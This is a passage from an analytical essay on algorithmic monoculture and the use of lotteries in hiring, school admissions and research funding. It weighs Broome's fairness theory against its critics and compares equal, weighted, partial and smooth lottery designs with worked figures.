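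Hedden and Raghavan's last case is repeated hiring, in which jobs last a year and everyone then reapplies. A model that never changed its ranking would leave out the same people every year, but they think any decent model would respond to recent performance and new qualifications. They add that polyculture can also leave out the same people every year. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, then A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C get the jobs again.

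All these arguments compare one model with several. They count much less against a lottery, and for repeated hiring they even support it. Hedden and Raghavan hold that inequality over time depends on how much the selection varies between periods, and a lottery adds variation directly. In the earlier example, an agency fills 250 places a year from a pool of 1,000 people whose scores never change, so selecting by score picks the same 250 every year. A lottery with equal chances would reach about 944 people over ten years, because only 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, would lose every time. More than half the pool would win two or three times, and only about 20 people would win more than five times.

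Repeated rounds matter even when each person can hold only one job at a time. If the three employers refilled all 750 jobs every year for ten years, an unchanging ranking would leave out the same 250 people every time. If a new lottery gave everyone an equal chance each year, a person's risk of going all ten years without a job would be less than one in a million.

Real scores change over time, so ranking reaches more people than these figures suggest. The feedback described earlier limits this effect, because getting a place raises a person's score. Few employers refill their jobs every year, so the calculation fits annual grants, seasonal work and yearly support programmes better than permanent posts.

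### Goods that one person can collect

Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument depends on *exclusive* goods, of which a person can take only one. Their examples are jobs, college places and mortgages. They contrast these with film awards. Every awards show can choose the same actor, so fewer actors would win anything if all the juries used one ranking. They expect competition to limit this, since nobody would watch the later shows if the winners were always the same.

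Interview shortlists are more like film awards than like jobs, because the cutoff doesn't move down when several employers shortlist the same person. Loan offers also work this way, though mortgages do not, because a borrower can hold several offers before accepting one. In the running example, independent draws for three shortlists would give at least one interview to about 434 of the 750 people below the decision boundary, and about 105 of the top 250 would get none.

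The supply of a good may not be fixed. Pymetrics used a preset cutoff, so recommending one applicant did not prevent it from recommending another. The fixed-jobs argument therefore does not explain why some of the applicants whom Bommasani and colleagues studied never got a recommendation. But the number of jobs available to recommended applicants may have been fixed, so the argument still limits what that finding shows about employment.

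Jain and colleagues claim that lotteries reduce systemic exclusion. Their formal model lets several decision-makers select the same person, and their hiring example concerns interview slots. Their results therefore apply to shortlists and repeated rounds, and are not a forecast of how many more people would find work.

The dispute then depends on whether an interview is worth having for someone who doesn't get the job. In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that an applicant has had a chance at a job only if the software lets a human consider her. She draws on *contractualism*, a moral theory on which an arrangement is wrong if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. She argues that people whom every firm's software screens out could reasonably reject monoculture if a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than move it to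 other people. Her preferred alternative is for each firm to randomise.

Her argument requires a lottery to reduce exclusion rather than only move it, so it depends on which good one counts. If the good is a job, a lottery only moves the exclusion, and her argument fails by its own standard. But a lottery does reduce exclusion if the good is human consideration.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still started the season with a chance of winning the championship. Likewise, an applicant had a chance while she was preparing her application, even if the software later rejected her. They grant that an interview can give a person practice and confidence. They also grant that human consideration might be good in itself, which would be a reason to spread it more evenly. But they think human consideration usually has little value to someone who doesn't get the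 job, especially if she never learns that she passed the screen.

They then study fully automated hiring, reasoning that if the most extreme form of monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too. I find this reasoning unconvincing because fully automated hiring has no stage where a person could overrule the model, which is much of what an interview is for. Suppose each of the three employers interviews 250 people and hires 50. The employers hire 150 people in total under either method. With a shared ranking, all 150 come from the same 250 applicants. With unrelated draws, they come from about 578, so someone the model wrongly ranked 400th has a chance to persuade an interviewer.

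How much this helps depends on how often interviewers disagree with the model. If they follow its scores, the extra interviews waste everyone's time. Hedden and Raghavan are also right that passing a filter is worth little by itself, so an employer should check who gets interviewed, and preferably who gets hired, as well as whom the software lets through.

### Why each decision needs its own draw

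The figure of 578 assumes that losing one draw has no effect on the next. If a vendor gave each person one random number and all three decision-makers ranked people by it, the 250 people with the best numbers would get a place from each of them and the SER would still be 0.75.

School admissions are a close comparison because many school systems use lotteries to choose between pupils with equal priority. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, describe the two common methods. Under *single tie-breaking*, one lottery orders the pupils for every school. Under *multiple tie-breaking*, each school holds its own lottery. *Credibility in school choice* (2026) notes that if schools have no preferences among pupils, a common lottery gives every school the same strict ranking, and three well-known matching procedures then produce the same result, with pupils choosing in order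 of their lottery numbers.

*Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities* (2026) shows that with separate lotteries, a pupil's chance of being rejected by every school is the product of the schools' cutoffs. This is the same as the independence baseline, except that a school's cutoff changes when pupils it would have admitted go elsewhere.

Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues (2026), in *Rules, Choice, and Chance*, simulated both lottery methods. New York gives each high school applicant a single lottery number. In the simulation, 1.5% of the luckiest tenth of applicants got no school, compared with 44.1% of the unluckiest tenth. The New York figures are estimates because the researchers had to reconstruct families' preferences from published totals. Luck matters less in Chile, which holds separate draws. The share of pupils there who got their first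 choice was 16 percentage points lower in the unluckiest tenth than in the luckiest, compared with 58.5 points in New York.

The two systems differ in other ways, so a simulated switch within Chile is better evidence. Using pupils' actual lists of schools, Mukhopadhyay and her co-authors found that a single lottery number would leave only 0.39 percentage points more of them without a school, or nearly 500 of 124,492. Peng and Garg's argument implies a small difference, since each pupil takes one seat. Some difference remains because pupils list only some of the schools and can run out of choices while seats elsewhere stay empty. But a single number would raise the share of pupils who get their first choice from 53.9% to 56.1%.

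The choice of method matters far more for goods that one person can receive more than once. The table shows how many of 1,000 people get at least one place.

| Setting | Shared ranking | One lottery number, reused | A new draw each time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three shortlists of 250 | 250 | 250 | 578 |
| Three employers with 250 jobs each, one job per person | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Ten yearly rounds of 250 places, scores unchanged | 250 | 250 | 944 |

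Draws can be linked by accident, for example if a vendor runs one lottery for all its clients or an agency keeps people's numbers from one year to the next. Under a 2026 reform, Chile calculates each lottery number from the pupil's ID and the programme's identifier instead of drawing it at random. Because the calculation includes the programme, a pupil still gets a different number for each one. An agency that used the same method for yearly rounds would have to add the year, or the same people would lose every time.

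Unequal odds also weaken the effect, even if the draws are separate. Suppose that half the pool has a 40% chance in each draw and the other half has 10%, so that each decision-maker still fills 250 places. After three draws, about 473 people still have no place, compared with 422 when the odds are equal.

A single agency can do better than independent draws by barring recent winners. If nobody could win twice until everyone had won once, the agency in the example would reach all 1,000 people in four years. Competing employers can't easily do this, because they don't see each other's shortlists and have little reason to avoid a good applicant whom a rival has also noticed.

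### A test for a particular setting

An organisation can check whether a lottery could reduce exclusion in its own setting by answering five questions.

1. Can a person who already has a place get another, from a different decision-maker or in a later round? If not, and if all the places get filled, a lottery cannot lower the SER. The case for one would have to rest on fairness or on what the decision-maker could learn from it.

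2. Does the present system reach fewer people than unrelated draws would? With equal odds, the share of people whom separate draws miss is, on average, the independence baseline. If three employers already shortlist 750 different people between them, switching to lotteries would cut that number to about 578.

3. Are there enough places to make a difference? If each of the three decision-makers had ten places instead of 250, separate draws would reach about 30 people instead of ten, and the SER would fall only from 99% to 97%.

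4. Is a first place worth more to someone than a second or third? This is likely for interviews if the interviewers make up their own minds, and unlikely if they just follow the model's score.

5. Will every decision-maker, in every round, hold a new draw? If they reuse people's numbers, the lottery will exclude as many people as the ranking did.

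## Deciding whether fairness calls for a lottery or only allows one for ties

If a lottery cannot reduce the number of people left without a place, the main argument for it has to be fairness. Fairness also matters when a lottery does reduce that number, because each person admitted from below the decision boundary displaces someone with a higher score, who can reasonably ask for a justification.

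Most philosophers think it fair to toss a coin when two people have equally good grounds for getting one place. They disagree about what to do when the grounds are unequal. John Broome, a philosopher and economist, thinks that fairness can require giving the person with the weaker case a chance too. Most others who write about lotteries think the person with the stronger case should simply win. The dispute matters because models calculate scores to several decimal places, so exact ties are rare. If lotteries were only for ties, an organisation that ranks people by model would hardly ever hold one.

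### Broome's argument from claims

In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asked when fairness requires choosing people by chance, and found that utilitarianism, which looks only at the total benefit, gives no adequate answer. In a 1990 paper, he based his own answer on *claims*, which are reasons to give someone a good because we owe it to her in particular. Claims can come from need, merit or a promise, and they vary in strength.

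A claim can be outweighed by other reasons, but it still counts when it is. Strict rights, by contrast, settle a matter by themselves. You have a strict right to the kidneys in your body, so nobody may take one from you, however much good it would do elsewhere. Claims also differ from utilities, which a decision-maker can add up across people. A hospital that allocates a kidney purely to produce the most benefit has nothing further to explain to the patient who goes without.

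Broome imagines a mission so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. The candidates are alike except that one of them would do the job better. Sending her would maximise utility, but her talent does not weaken her claim to stay behind, which is as strong as anyone else's. Sending her without a draw is therefore unfair to her, even if it is the right thing to do.

Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. If the hospital gives it to one of them, the other's claim remains unmet. Broome thinks fairness is purely comparative, so the hospital would treat both patients with perfect fairness by giving the kidney to neither. But that would waste the kidney, and the good of saving a life outweighs the unfairness of saving only one. A coin toss is the next best option. The patients still end up unequal, but the hospital has treated them equally in one respect, by giving them the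 same chance. Broome calls this chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

Critics have often taken this phrase to mean that a chance is a small good in itself, given as a consolation prize. They object that a chance is worth nothing if the person loses. Piller argues in *Treating Broome Fairly* that they have misread the theory. The lottery partly satisfies the demand to treat people equally, whether or not the loser gains anything from having had a chance.

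Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, points out an odd consequence of the comparative view. If I owe Jack and Jill £50 each and burn all my money, I have treated them equally, but hardly fairly. Hooker would amend the theory to require satisfying claims as far as possible as well as in proportion. The amendment does not affect the case for lotteries, since it only rules out wasting the good.

Broome extends the theory to unequal claims by saying that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. This is easy with money. If Joe has promised Jack £400 and Jill £800 but has only £600, he should pay Jack £200 and Jill £400. When the good is indivisible, Broome divides the chances instead, so someone whose claim is twice as strong gets twice the chance.

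Jain and colleagues draw two conditions from this theory. Let cᵢ be the strength of person i's claim and wᵢ her chance of getting the next place.

1. If cᵢ > cⱼ, then wᵢ > wⱼ. People with stronger claims get better odds.
2. If cᵢ > 0, then wᵢ > 0. Stronger claims do not completely override weaker ones.

Top-k selection breaks both conditions because no one below the cutoff has a chance, whether they rank 251st or last. An equal-odds lottery gives everyone a chance but ignores differences in strength.

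The conditions are much weaker than Broome's. If two people have claims of 0.51 and 0.49, odds of 99 to 1 would satisfy both conditions. As Jain and colleagues write them, the conditions also do not require equal odds for people with equal claims, a requirement at the core of Broome's theory. An organisation could meet them with a scheme that hardly differs from ranking.

According to Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, the theory implies that a cutoff is fair only if everyone above it has an equally strong claim and everyone below it has none. That could be true of an exam that entitles everyone who passes to a university education, with places then assigned by a lottery that gives each of them an equal chance. It is rarely true of a model's scores, which change gradually from one person to the next.

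### The case for ranking unequal claims

Most philosophers who write about lotteries think they are just only when there is no good reason to choose one person over another. If two applicants are equally qualified, any other reason for choosing between them, such as a family connection, is likely to be a bad one, and a lottery excludes it. But a lottery would ignore a good reason when one applicant is better qualified. The political theorist Peter Stone concludes that impartiality requires always giving the good to the person with the strongest claim.

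If lotteries are used only to break ties, the decision-maker can tell a person who loses outside a tie that someone else had a stronger claim. In a weighted lottery, the person with the strongest claim can lose, and the decision-maker can tell her only that she was not drawn.

The philosopher George Sher goes further. He thinks "strongest claim" partly means that nobody else may take the good against the holder's wishes. If so, Broome is misusing the word "claim", but he could choose another and keep his theory. A more serious objection is that reasons can guide action only if we can weigh them against each other and reach a verdict. Broome accepts this for morality as a whole. He holds that claims also ought to be satisfied, that satisfying more of them is better, and that this can outweigh fairness. He denies only that fairness itself consists in weighing one person's claim against another's.

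Hooker adds that we often reward merit without dividing the reward in proportion to it. An employer does not split a job between candidates by merit, and the first company to patent a medicine takes all the profit, even if a rival was only months behind. He thinks prior agreements probably decide whether the winner takes all. This counts against a lottery wherever an employer has told applicants that the best candidate will get the job.

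Hedden and Raghavan object that Broome gives no argument for using a lottery when claims are unequal. He says only that if people with exactly equal claims should have equal chances, it is implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have none. They find this far from obvious, and note that job applicants are seldom equally qualified.

Their charge overlooks an argument from Broome's 1984 paper, which Piller reports. If lotteries were fair only for exact ties, the smallest difference between two claims would outweigh all the fairness a lottery brings, and fairness is too important for that. Piller finds this persuasive but admits that it will not convince a defender of ranking, who thinks a draw between unequal claims brings no fairness.

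Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, uses a different argument to reach a conclusion similar to that of the defenders of ranking. He accepts that a lottery may contribute something to fairness, but he thinks this counts only after we have made the outcome as fair as possible, so fairer chances could never make up for a less fair outcome.

Neither side has a proof. Piller notes that "treat equal claims equally" can be extended to unequal claims in two ways, by satisfying them in proportion or by satisfying the strongest. Proportion fits divisible goods better. If two people make such a good together and one does slightly more of the work, it would be strange to give her all of it. Those who favour satisfying the strongest claim have to explain why the same slight difference should give her everything when the good can't be divided. Hooker's point about prior agreements explains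 this for some competitions, but not for a kidney or a place on a public training course.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that even if Broome is right, giving people chances between 0 and 1 does not always bring us closer to fairness. Suppose fair odds for two people are 90% and 10%. Ranking gives them 100% and 0%, so each person's chance is off by 10 percentage points. A coin toss puts each off by 40 points. For two people, a coin toss comes closer to proportional odds than ranking does only if the stronger claim is less than three times as strong as the weaker one. An organisation that wants to follow Broome but can hold only an equal draw should therefore keep people with very different claims out of the same draw.

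### Hooker's objection in numbers

Hooker imagines a medicine that could save either your life or his little finger. If a life matters about a thousand times as much as a little finger, a lottery weighted by how much each person stands to lose would give you a 999 in 1,000 chance of the medicine and him a 1 in 1,000 chance. In a thousand such draws, one person on average would die so that someone else could keep a finger. He thinks it would be wrong to take any risk that you lose.

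Jain and colleagues restate the objection with two patients who both need one kidney. Assume that each will die without it and that their claims are their chances of surviving with it, p and q, where p is the larger and the two add up to 1. If the patient with the better chance always gets the kidney, the expected number of survivals is p. If the hospital draws lots with odds in proportion to the claims, it is p² + q². The difference is

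p − (p² + q²) = q(p − q).

In words, the average cost is the chance that the weaker claim wins, multiplied by what the hospital loses when that happens.

| Survival chances | Chance that the weaker claim wins | Loss when it does | Average cost of the draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 49% | 0.02 | 0.0098 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.1250 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.0800 |
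| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1% | 0.98 | 0.0098 |

The draw reduces expected survivals by 0.0098 both when the patients' chances are almost equal and when one is almost certain to live with the kidney and the other almost certain to die. Most people would find the draw much more acceptable in the nearly equal case. Since the average loss is the same, their objection to the other case is to the one draw in a hundred in which the kidney goes to a patient who will almost certainly die anyway, and a patient whom it would almost certainly have saved dies too. A hospital that cares only about average results should worry more about the cases in between, such as chances of 0.75 and 0.25, where the draw loses an average of one life in every eight draws.

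Piller thinks Hooker's example is muddled because the two people stand to gain such different things. He prefers a case where both stand to gain the same thing, in which two people finish a task early and one of them can go home. He thinks a draw is a good idea if one did only slightly more of the work, but he would be uneasy if she did much more, because the draw could send the other person home.

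Piller argues that Broome's theory can accommodate both reactions, because there are two kinds of unfairness to compare. Ranking takes away the chance that the person with the weaker claim would have had in a draw, while a draw risks giving that person the good. When fair odds would be 51% and 49%, ranking takes away a 49% chance, while the worst result of the draw is only slightly unfair. When they would be 90% and 10%, ranking takes away only a 10% chance, while the draw could reward someone who did a ninth as much work. He judges the draw fairer in the first case and ranking fairer in the second. This judgement does not follow from Broome's theory, but Broome did recommend lotteries when claims are "equal or roughly equal".

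On this reading, Broome's argument supports a draw among people near the decision boundary better than a weighted draw across the whole pool. Jain and colleagues propose such a partial lottery in response to Hooker. It gives some places to the highest-ranked people and excludes those furthest below the boundary. The excluded people still have claims that the scheme overrides, but on Piller's view, losing a very small chance is a small unfairness.

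*Fair by chance?* (2026) takes the opposite view of lopsided cases. It argues that when a costly treatment, such as immunotherapy, works for relatively few patients, each patient's chance of receiving it should match her estimated chance of responding well. Suppose 50 patients have a 40% chance of responding and another 50 have a 20% chance. On average, the rule would treat 20 of the first group and 10 of the second, and about 10 patients would respond. Giving all 30 treatments to the first group would help about 12. The paper accepts such losses as a consequence of fairness.

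### When everyone uses the same criteria

Vredenburgh thinks the case for ranking is strongest for single decisions, the kind discussed so far, and weakens when a person faces a series of decisions under the same rule. She also points out that a qualified person usually has no claim to a job at any particular firm, only to a job at one firm or another. That claim can still be met if one firm refuses the person, but not if every firm does.

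Her main example is a society where kidneys are scarce and every hospital gives them to the most severely ill. You have a moderate kidney disease that makes your life considerably worse. Every hospital uses the same criteria, so you will never be among the strongest claimants and never have a chance of a transplant. In Broome's words, it was "never on the cards". She thinks you have a serious complaint, even if every hospital has judged the strength of your claim correctly.

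A defender of ranking will reply that someone with a weaker claim should accept losing each time, because she would have wanted the same rule if her claim had been the strongest. Vredenburgh answers that the rules that determine who has the strongest claim are arbitrary in three ways. A just society could have organised its institutions on different principles. Given the principles it has, it could have adopted different rules. And officials could reasonably have interpreted those rules differently. For instance, a different but equally defensible scale of severity might have put you near the top of the kidney list.

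She then compares the objections to each way of allocating the good. Giving it to everyone with a claim would cost too much. Equal odds would wrong the people who met the published criteria, because an institution that publishes criteria in effect promises to follow them. Always choosing the strongest claim would leave some people with no chance because of rules that could easily have been different. A weighted lottery keeps most of the advantage the rules promised and still gives the others a chance, so she thinks nobody would have as strong an objection to it.

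This argument answers Hedden and Raghavan's charge better than Broome did, because it gives a reason why someone with a weaker claim should have a chance. It is stronger for interview shortlists and yearly grants than for the kidney example. A lottery for kidneys, like one for jobs, would only change who goes without, and it would take kidneys from sicker people.

The argument also supports only something weaker than a fully proportional lottery. If the complaint is that other reasonable criteria would have favoured you, the natural remedy is to choose at random among equally good models, as Creel and Hellman suggested. Vredenburgh agrees that this gives a chance to everyone whom at least one model would select, though probably not a proportional chance. Someone whom every reasonable model rejects would still have no chance, but she would have much less reason to complain that the rules are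 arbitrary.

If published rules create claims, as her point about promises implies, an organisation can change what applicants may expect by announcing a lottery in advance. A top scorer who applied knowing that the organisation would draw lots cannot say that it broke a promise to rank them first, but they can still appeal to their need or merit.

### Measuring claims, and doing without them

Setting lottery odds in proportion to people's claims requires knowing how many times stronger one claim is than another. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argued in 2015 that this is almost impossible to calculate, and concluded that fairness does not require it. Jain and colleagues reply that every method of allocation has to define and measure something. They are right, but they understate the difficulty, because a ranking requires only the order of the claims.

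Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, replies that difficulty in measuring claims has no bearing on what fairness requires. Piller adds that claims are sometimes easy to measure, as when one person spent nine hours on a shared task and another spent one. For harder cases he would accept a range of odds, and he suggests that one could pick a number from it at random to use in the draw. If one person is about to lose an arm and another a finger, for example, he puts the right chance for the first person between roughly 75% and 98%. If every number in that range is equally likely, that person's overall chance is the midpoint, 86.5%, so one might as well use that from the start.

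A decision-maker also has to say what people have a claim *to*. Piller asks whether young patients have stronger claims to scarce treatment than old ones. They do if everyone has a claim to a reasonably long life, but not if the claim is only to medical attention. Choosing what a model should predict raises the same question. In an example with Swiss unemployment records, Jain and colleagues measure a person's claim to job-search help by how long she would stay unemployed without it. An agency might instead predict who would benefit most from the help. A person with very poor prospects could score high on the first model and low on the second, and making the models more accurate would not show which score measures her claim.

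Lotteries can also be defended without a theory of claims. In *Organizations selecting people*, a paper read to the Royal Statistical Society in 1997, Boyle holds that a fair process treats people as equals if they are not measurably different. If a model's scores are reliable only to within 0.03, they don't show whether a person who scores 0.700 is better than one who scores 0.699. Stone's followers can accept a lottery between them because, as far as anyone can tell, no reason remains to prefer one over the other.

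Near-ties of this kind may be very common. Jain and colleagues report that in a US census dataset researchers use to test income prediction, 95% of people match both high earners and low earners on every recorded feature. A model will therefore often treat people alike whose outcomes will differ. Its predictions can still be useful, since 90 of 100 matching people may be high earners.

If the estimates are any good, even uncertain ones, choosing the person with the higher estimate is slightly more likely to turn out well in a single decision than drawing lots. But the decision-maker gives up very little by drawing lots, and the loser cannot show that she had the stronger claim.

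The philosopher Tim Henning argues that where claims are equal, any arbitrary choice is as good as a lottery, such as picking the person whose name comes first alphabetically. On this view, the organisation could skip the draw and let the meaningless third decimal place decide. Vredenburgh replies that arbitrary picking would match unequal claims only by coincidence. A more practical objection, for anyone worried about exclusion, is that a fixed arbitrary rule would favour the same people each time, as reused lottery numbers do, so Zoe would lose to Aaron in every round.

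When near-ties are treated as ties, any band with a sharp edge will separate some people whom the model cannot distinguish. With a margin of 0.03 around a boundary of 0.700, for example, a person who scores 0.671 enters the draw and a person who scores 0.669 does not. Lottery odds that decrease gradually as scores decrease would reduce this problem, as would odds that depend on the uncertainty of each person's prediction.

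### Where a draw would be wrong

Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal. A court has no fixed number of acquittals to distribute, and each defendant has a right to a decision based on the evidence in her own case. Drawing lots would therefore be unfair, whatever the odds.

The same applies outside the courts whenever a decision-maker can give everyone what she is due. Piller imagines a teacher who marks essays by rolling dice. Every student gets the same treatment and the marks look reasonable, but none gets the proper reading they are owed. Likewise, if the law entitles every disabled applicant to a benefit, the agency should assess each application on its merits. If it runs out of money, it should not use a lottery to disguise its failure to pay what it owes.

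Some people have no claim, or one so weak that a draw should leave them out. Vredenburgh considers an orchestra that gives a tiny chance to everyone who longs to play in it. Suppose that 50 trained musicians apply along with 10,000 people who have never played, and that each musician's claim is 100 times as strong as each untrained applicant's. In a draw weighted by strength of claim, the untrained applicants would have two thirds of the total weight, so one of them would probably get the first seat. Vredenburgh argues that equality does not demand a chance at every good for everyone, and that the interests of others can justify leaving out very weak claims. In practice, eligibility rules have to exclude these claims, and a proportional draw makes it more important to set those rules carefully.

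A lottery can be fairer and still be the wrong choice. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) considers a rescuer who can save either five people or one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. Similar reasoning applies to choosing surgeons or air traffic controllers, where other people could die if a much weaker candidate won the draw.

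### Questions for the decision-maker

An agency with 250 training places and 1,000 eligible people should first ask whether it could offer more places. If the course is cheap and everyone in the pool has a good claim to it, rationing by any method needs a justification. If places are scarce, the agency has to decide whether a person's claim to one depends on how badly she needs the training, how much she would gain from it, or how hard she has worked to qualify. It can then check whether its model predicts that or only something that was easy to record.

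If the agency's published rules say that the highest scorers will get in, it should change them before the next round opens, not during a round. It should also find out whether the people it refuses can get similar training elsewhere, and whether the other providers use different criteria. The case for a draw is stronger if they can't, or if the other providers use the same criteria.

The hardest question is how different two people's claims can be before a draw between them becomes unfair. Both sides of the philosophical dispute allow a draw between people whom the model cannot tell apart. For other people, the agency has to make a moral judgement, and looking at real cases helps. It could take the files of the people ranked 240th, 260th, 400th and 900th and ask, for each pair, whether it would be harder to defend telling the lower-ranked person that she never had a chance or telling the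 higher-ranked person that she lost a draw to someone with a weaker claim. The rank at which the answers change is a reasonable place to end the lottery.

The agency should also ask who else a worse choice would harm, such as an employer waiting for trained staff, and how large a loss it would accept for fairness. It should record that limit before it sees who would win or lose under each scheme.

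## Setting the odds from the scores

An organisation that holds a lottery must give each eligible person a *selection probability*, her overall chance of getting a place. These probabilities add up to k, the number of places, so raising one person's chance means lowering someone else's. The main ways to set them are an equal draw, a weighted lottery that fills one place at a time, a partial lottery, and a newer design called the Clipped Linear Lottery.

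We can compare the schemes using two examples. In the small one, three people with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 compete for two places. The large one is the earlier pool of 1,000 people and 250 places, now with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the decision boundary is at 0.75. We assume that each score is the person's true chance of success. The *expected utility* of a scheme is then the average score of the people it selects. In the small example, top-k selection picks the first two people and has an expected utility of 0.75.

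### An equal draw

The simplest scheme puts the eligible people in random order and gives places to the first k. Everyone has a chance of k/n, which is 67% in the small example and 25% in the large one. The draw ignores the scores, so errors in the model can't affect anyone's chance, and the expected utility is the average score of the pool, 0.6 in the small example.

With an equal draw, only the eligibility rules distinguish between people. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, report that several research funders, including the European Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation, draw equally among all proposals above a minimum quality. The minimum becomes a new cutoff, so a proposal just below it has no chance, while one just above it has the same chance as the best proposal in the pool.

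### A weighted lottery, one place at a time

Jain and colleagues fill the places in rounds, giving people with higher scores better odds. In each round, a person's chance of winning is her score divided by the total score of everyone still in the draw. Each winner leaves the draw before the next round.

Think of the three people as holding nine, six and three tickets. The first person can get one of the two places in three ways:

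- She wins the first round, with a chance of 9/18, or 0.50.
- The second person wins the first round (6/18) and she wins the next (9/12), which adds 0.25.
- The third person wins the first round (3/18) and she wins the next (9/15), which adds 0.10.

Her selection probability is therefore 0.85. The same method gives 0.73 for the second person and 0.42 for the third. Expected utility is (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.6 + 0.42 × 0.3)/2, or 0.665, which lies between the values for the equal draw and top-k selection.

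The scheme meets both of Jain and colleagues' fairness conditions in every round, since higher scores bring better odds and everyone with a score above zero has a chance. But while the scores are in the ratio 3:2:1, the selection probabilities are closer to 2:1.8:1. A person who has won can't use her remaining tickets, so the later places go disproportionately to people with fewer tickets. Yu (2010), in *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement*, proves that when the weights differ, the selection probabilities are always more even than the weights, and that they get more even as the number of places grows. With three places, all three people would be certain of one.

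Exactly proportional odds are possible here. They would be 1, 0.67 and 0.33, with an expected utility of 0.70. To get them, an organisation has to calculate the probabilities first and then use a drawing method that produces them. Each person's probability is k times their score, divided by the total score of the pool. If that comes to more than 1 for someone, that person gets a guaranteed place, and the organisation repeats the calculation for the remaining people and places.

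The flattening is mild when there are few places for many people. In the large example, where a quarter of the pool gets in, the top scorer has a 45% chance, compared with 50% under proportional odds. Applicants may be more surprised that the top scorer would lose more often than not. The person ranked last scores about 0.0005 and has a 0.03% chance, which is enough to meet the fairness conditions but would mean little to her.

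The odds also depend on where the scale starts, which is a more awkward problem. When tickets are proportional to scores, one person can get 50 times as many as another on a scale from 0 to 1, but at most twice as many on a scale from 400 to 800, even if both scales rank the same people in the same order with the same relative gaps. Weighting by score makes sense only if a score of zero means that a person has no claim.

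### A partial lottery

Jain and colleagues' partial lottery limits the draw to people near the decision boundary. It has two settings, the number of places in the draw (k′) and the number of people who compete for them (n′). Of the k places available, k − k′ go outright to the people with the highest scores. The next n′ people draw for the remaining k′ places, and everyone below them gets nothing. The whole pool of n people is in the draw when k′ = k and n′ = n, and there is no draw when k′ = 0.

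Choosing ranks is often easier than choosing k′ and n′ directly. If an agency wants to guarantee places down to rank a and end the draw at rank b, then k′ = k − a and n′ = b − a. Suppose the agency with 250 training places compares people's files and decides that the top 150 should be sure of a place and nobody below rank 400 should enter the draw. It then draws for the remaining 100 places among the 250 people ranked 151 to 400, whose average chance is 40%.

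Jain and colleagues mostly study a different setting, in which half the places go into the draw and n′ equals k. In the large example, the top 125 people get places, and the people ranked 126th to 375th draw for the other 125. The draw includes equal numbers of people from above and below the boundary.

The weakness of this scheme is that if everyone in the draw has the same chance, the odds drop sharply at both edges of the draw. They fall from 100% for the person ranked 125th to 50% for the person ranked 126th, and from 50% to zero between the people ranked 375th and 376th. Top-k selection has a single drop of 100 percentage points, and an equal partial lottery splits it into two drops that add up to 100 points. Changing k′ and n′ changes where the drops occur and their sizes, but can't remove them.

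Jain and colleagues weight the draw by score, but this helps only a little because people near the boundary have similar scores. In this example, chances within the group would range from about 56% to 44%, still leaving a drop of about 44 percentage points at each edge.

### What one changed review can do

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) argue in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* that these edges defeat much of the purpose of a lottery. Funders adopt lotteries partly so that reviewers can stop arguing over tiny differences near the funding line. With three groups, a tiny difference can still decide whether a proposal is rejected, entered in the draw, or guaranteed funding, so reviewers have two lines to argue over instead of one.

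In their example, eight proposals compete for two awards. The best proposal gets one award, and the next two each have a one-half chance of getting the other. If one reviewer raises the fourth proposal's score by a single point, that proposal joins the draw. Its chance rises from zero to one third, and the chances of the two proposals already in the draw fall from one half to one third, although nothing about them has changed.

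Goldberg and colleagues measured how large such jumps can be with real review scores from two machine learning conferences, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024, and from the Swiss National Science Foundation, which funds research. They tested two lottery designs that use a range of plausible scores for each candidate to decide who enters the draw. One was based on the Swiss foundation's procedure, and the other was MERIT, their own earlier design. They tried every possible one-point change to a single review to find the one that shifted the selection probabilities most. The table shows the largest change in any one candidate's chance of selection when the lottery selected 10% of candidates.

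| Reviews | Candidates | MERIT | Swiss procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR 2025 | 3,710 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 4,034 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Swiss National Science Foundation | 353 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

These are worst cases, so most one-point changes would do much less. The conference figures come from simulations in which accepted papers competed for talks. The researchers also built each range of scores by leaving out one reviewer at a time, whereas the Swiss foundation uses a statistical model of its reviewers. The last figure shows that designs with sharp edges can be very unstable with ordinary review scores, but given these differences, it does not show that a real Swiss applicant's chance ever depended this heavily on one point.

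An organisation that uses a predictive model faces the same problem when it corrects a mistake in someone's record or retrains the model on slightly different data.

### The Clipped Linear Lottery

Goldberg and colleagues call a scheme *smooth* if small changes in scores can cause only small changes in people's chances. Let X be a table of reviews with r scores between 0 and 1 for each of n candidates, and let X′ be the same table after some of the scores have changed. Let pᵢ(X) be candidate i's selection probability. The scheme is *L-smooth* if, for every X and X′,

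Σᵢ |pᵢ(X) − pᵢ(X′)| ≤ L × Σᵢⱼ |Xᵢⱼ − X′ᵢⱼ|.

If one review changes by 0.1, the sizes of the changes in everyone's chances add up to at most 0.1 × L. The number of places is fixed, so gains and losses each make up half of that total, and no single person's chance can change by more than 0.05 × L.

Adding up the shifts in chances matters because an unstable scheme can shift many chances by a small amount each. In one test on the ICLR data, with a third of the papers selected, the most disruptive change moved no paper's chance by more than 0.001, but the shifts totaled about 0.6 of a place.

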